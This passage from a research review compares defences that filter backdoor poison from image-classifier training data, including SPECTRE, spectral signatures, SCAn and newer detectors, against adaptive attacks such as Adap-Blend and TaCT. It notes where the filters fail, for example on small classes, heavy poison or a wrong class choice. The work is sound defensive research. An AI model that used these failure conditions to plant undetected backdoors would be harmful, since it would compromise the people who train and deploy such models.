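The choice of rule could matter as much as the change of network. With the same representations, if the target class ranks third, the one-class rule removes no poison, while the five-class rule may remove most of it. Neither paper reports results for both rules on the same network.

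Good indirect evidence suggests that SPECTRE often cleaned the wrong class. With VGG-16, spectral signatures removed more than half of each Adap attack's payload, while SPECTRE removed none. With the poison that prominent, SPECTRE would probably have removed at least some of it if it had examined the right class. The benchmark has a starker case on GTSRB, where spectral signatures removed 98.7% of TaCT's payload and SPECTRE again removed none. When Yang and colleagues gave SPECTRE the right class, it removed at least 85% of TaCT's payload on all three of their data sets.

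Class size may explain why SPECTRE chooses the wrong class on GTSRB, though nobody has tested this. SPECTRE removes the same number of images from every class in a trial run, then scores each class using the covariance of the images that remain. That number is about 4.5% of a class on CIFAR-10, but on GTSRB with a payload of 0.5% it is about 290 images, or a third of an average class.

Removing extreme images shrinks a class's estimated covariance even if the class is clean. Along a single normally distributed direction, the full class has 1.3 times the variance of the images that remain after cutting the outer 4.5%, and about 3.5 times after cutting the outer third. The effect on each direction is weaker when there are many dimensions, but small clean classes could still score higher than the poisoned one.

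### Network size

Spectral signatures allows a cleaner comparison of networks because it removed the same number of images from every class in both Qi papers. On CIFAR-10, its elimination rate rose from 13.3% with ResNet-20 to 51.6% with ResNet-18 for Adap-Blend, and from 53.8% to 91.8% for plain Blend. The rate fell for other triggers, from 62.9% to 25.3% for TaCT, from 94.4% to 58.7% for CL, and from 10.0% to 1.1% for Adap-Patch. The larger network seems to make blended triggers easier to detect, but not poison in general.

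SPECTRE's own results also suggest a real difference for Adap-Blend. With ResNet-20, it removed an average of 6.9% of the payload over three runs. It can remove payload only when it cleans the right class, but even if it did so in just one run, it removed only about 21% in that run. That is far below the 90.2% with ResNet-18, so a poor choice of class can't explain the whole gap. This argument doesn't apply to Adap-Patch, where the more generous rule might account for the entire rise from 0% to 77.8%.

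The benchmark paper plots Adap-Blend's representations in ResNet-18 and ResNet-20 and describes much stronger separation in ResNet-18. It notes that ResNet-18 has 11.2 million parameters, while this version of ResNet-20 has only 270,000. The idea that this difference in capacity causes the difference in separation remains a conjecture, because the networks also differ in layout and in the length of their representations (512 entries in ResNet-18 and 64 in ResNet-20).

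Against Adap-Blend, spectral signatures also did well with VGG-16, another large network, and badly with the compact MobileNet-V2, which fits the idea that network size matters. One possible reason is that a large network memorises more of the regularization samples individually, so they do less to stop it relying on the trigger. The attack's success rate was also higher on ResNet-18 (84.8% against 76.5%). Widening ResNet-20 step by step, with everything else fixed, would test this directly.

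### Data augmentation

The original experiments tested augmentation, but the published tables give only the better of the two results for each filter, so a reader can't tell how large augmentation's effect was or which attacks it exposed.

The benchmark paper describes no such selection. Some filters may therefore look worse on ResNet-18 only because they used one detection model instead of the better of two. This may be why spectral signatures scores lower on TaCT and CL.

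### When poison fills the class

Yang and colleagues found that SPECTRE removed only 17.2% of Adap-Blend's payload on CIFAR-100, but it removed only 20.2% of plain Blend's as well. SPECTRE's poor result on this dataset is therefore weak evidence that Adap-Blend is stealthy.

In both tests, half of the target class was poisoned. The published rates imply that in the Adap-Blend test SPECTRE deleted about 500 images, of which 86 were poisoned. Deleting the same number at random would have removed about 250 poisoned images, so SPECTRE must have treated the genuine images as the outliers and removed more than 400 of them. For plain Blend on Tiny ImageNet, where two thirds of the class was poisoned, it removed nearly every genuine image in the class.

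Yang and colleagues' version also had a smaller budget, deleting only as many images as were poisoned instead of the usual 1.5 times as many. On CIFAR-10 it removed about 417 of 500 Adap-Blend images, and a larger budget might have caught some of the other 83.

*SoK: The Last Line of Defense* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025), which reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences and reported more than 3,000 new experiments, found a similar pattern for spectral signatures. On CIFAR-100, attacks still succeeded 41.4% of the time on average after this filter was applied at a poison rate of 0.5%, and 95.3% at 20%. Part of the increase must come from the attacks, which get stronger with more poison. But for attacks that change labels, even a rate of 0.5% makes a third of the target class poison, and 1% makes it half, at which point the filter's score no longer separates poisoned from clean samples.

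Tamang suggests adjusting activation clustering's fixed size limit for each class, or replacing it with a calibrated statistical test. Neither change would help the spectral signatures method, because it has no such limit.

No study has varied class size or imbalance alone. CIFAR-10 and GTSRB also differ in their images, number of classes, training schedules and augmentation, so a failure on GTSRB doesn't show which difference caused it.

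### SCAn and TaCT

SCAn caught all the TaCT poison on CIFAR-10 and none on GTSRB in the Qi paper that used ResNet-20, but these results were reversed in the one that used ResNet-18. On GTSRB, the ResNet-18 paper also raised the payload from 0.3% to 0.5%, which should help SCAn because its score grows with the number of poisoned images. On CIFAR-10, the payload, number of cover samples and threshold were the same in both papers, so the remaining possible explanations are the network, augmentation and chance.

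Yang and colleagues' result is even harder to reconcile with earlier work. SCAn missed the poisoned class in their CIFAR-10 test, which used 2% payload and 3% cover samples. Tang and colleagues had used the same percentages, and in their test SCAn identified the poisoned classes without flagging any clean ones.

On CIFAR-10, SCAn had 30 clean images per class, or 300 in total, to learn how clean images vary. That is too few to estimate a full covariance matrix if it used ResNet-18's standard 512-entry representation. A bad estimate would also explain why SCAn missed BadNets and several other ordinary attacks on CIFAR-10. But it doesn't explain the results on CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, where SCAn had 3,000 and 6,000 clean images and caught nearly every ordinary attack, but still missed TaCT.

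### Attack settings and errors in the record

Yang and colleagues used a larger Adap-Blend payload on CIFAR-10 than the original experiments did. The benchmark's settings are less clear. Its paper lists payload rates on GTSRB of 0.3% for Adap-Patch and 0.5% for Adap-Blend, but it has probably swapped the two rows. Spectral signatures deletes more clean images when there is more payload. It deleted 17.8% of them for another attack listed at 0.3% and 25.3% for another listed at 0.5%, but 25.4% for Adap-Patch and 17.9% for Adap-Blend. A swap would also explain why the regularization counts listed for CIFAR-10 are the reverse of the original ones, and would mean that the attacks themselves followed the original recipe.

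At least one other pair of entries in the benchmark looks wrong. Activation clustering removed none of the Trojan payload on CIFAR-10, yet the attack's success rate after retraining fell from 99.9% to 1.7%.

Some scores also vary too much for three runs to give a reliable average. The 51.6% score for spectral signatures against Adap-Blend has a standard deviation of 30.4 points. Activation clustering removed an average of 65.6% of the poisoned samples from plain Blend, with a standard deviation of 46.4 points, which probably means it worked in two runs and failed in the third. Abad and colleagues repeated a BadNets test on CIFAR-100 ten times for each defence and found that attack success varied widely for more than half of the defences.

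### Newer detectors in an independent test

Yang and colleagues' comparison also covers detectors that earlier benchmarks left out. On CIFAR-10, FLARE removed 97.8% of the poison from plain Blend but 1.0% from Adap-Blend, and Beatrix's removal rate fell from 96.2% to 40.8%. Both attacks used the same payload and network, so these drops are good evidence that the adaptive design hides poison from more than the four filters it was built to evade.

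AGPD, which examines the gradients of a network's activations, removed 97.8% of the poisoned images from plain Blend and 97.0% of those from Adap-Blend, with almost no loss of clean data. On Tiny ImageNet, however, it caught none of the plain Blend images, and it deleted a third of the clean images while catching Adap-Blend. A ranking of defenses on one data set therefore can't be assumed to hold on another.

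In a replication on CIFAR-10, confusion training removed none of Adap-Blend's payload with 300 clean images, although its designers had reported removing 92.7% with 250. It did remove 98.6% on CIFAR-100 and 85.0% on Tiny ImageNet. The higher payload is unlikely to explain the CIFAR-10 failure, because the designers' own tests found nearly complete removal for most payloads up to 10%. Pan and colleagues had already warned that the method depends on its settings, and this failure may be another example.

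Yang and colleagues presented their own detector, as did Qi and colleagues in their benchmark, and researchers tend to know best how to tune their own method. Abad and colleagues, who had no new defence to promote, ran every method at its default settings, which they say probably underestimates several of them. They did not test TaCT or either Adap attack.

### What a fair test needs

The most important comparison is with an ordinary attack that uses the same trigger, payload size, network and data but leaves out the adaptive part. If the filter catches no poisoned samples, this comparison is needed to tell whether the adaptive part is responsible or the filter simply doesn't work in that setting. Papers should use a payload size at which the attack succeeds and hides well, and should also report it as a share of the target class.

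A test should use several detection models, including small and large networks, trained with and without augmentation and with several random seeds, and it should report every result, not just the best one. Each filter should also run twice, once choosing the class itself and once with the class supplied. Comparing the two runs would show whether the filter failed to find the poisoned class or the poison inside it. For SPECTRE, this would take little extra compute because researchers could reuse the same representations. Running it on ResNet-20 and ResNet-18 with one class, with five, and with the right class supplied would do much to resolve the conflict at the start of this section.

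Elimination rates should be read alongside attack success rates after retraining. In the benchmark, SPECTRE left about 33 of 150 Adap-Patch payload samples on CIFAR-10, but the attack's success rate still fell from 100% to 1.1%. Spectral signatures removed about half of Adap-Blend's payload samples, and that attack still succeeded 41.5% of the time.

As a control, Yang and colleagues deleted images at random, removing as many from each class as their detector had. The attacks then succeeded 93.6% of the time on CIFAR-10 but only 59.6% on Tiny ImageNet. A filter can therefore weaken a backdoor considerably on data with small classes just by deleting much of the target class.

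The filter should also be tested on clean data, since most data sets a defender checks presumably contain no poison. In the benchmark, spectral signatures deleted 15.0% of an unpoisoned CIFAR-10 and 39.1% of an unpoisoned GTSRB, while SCAn deleted about 2% of each. Those losses depend on the poison rate the defender assumes. All three sets of experiments in the table gave SPECTRE the true payload size, and none tested the Adap attacks with a wrong estimate. If the defender estimated half the true number, the usual budget would let the filter remove at most three quarters of the payload, even with a perfect ranking.

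Finally, tests should use an attacker who knows the filter. Only about 58% of the defences that Abad and colleagues reviewed had been tested against an attacker who adapts to them. Rerunning Adap-Blend against a new detector doesn't meet this standard, because its designers adapted it to older filters. Pan and colleagues came closer when they let the attacker optimise the poisoned images against a copy of ASSET. Such a test should state what the attacker knows about the network, the clean images and the rule for choosing classes, since hiding any of these from the attacker could make a filter look stronger than it is.
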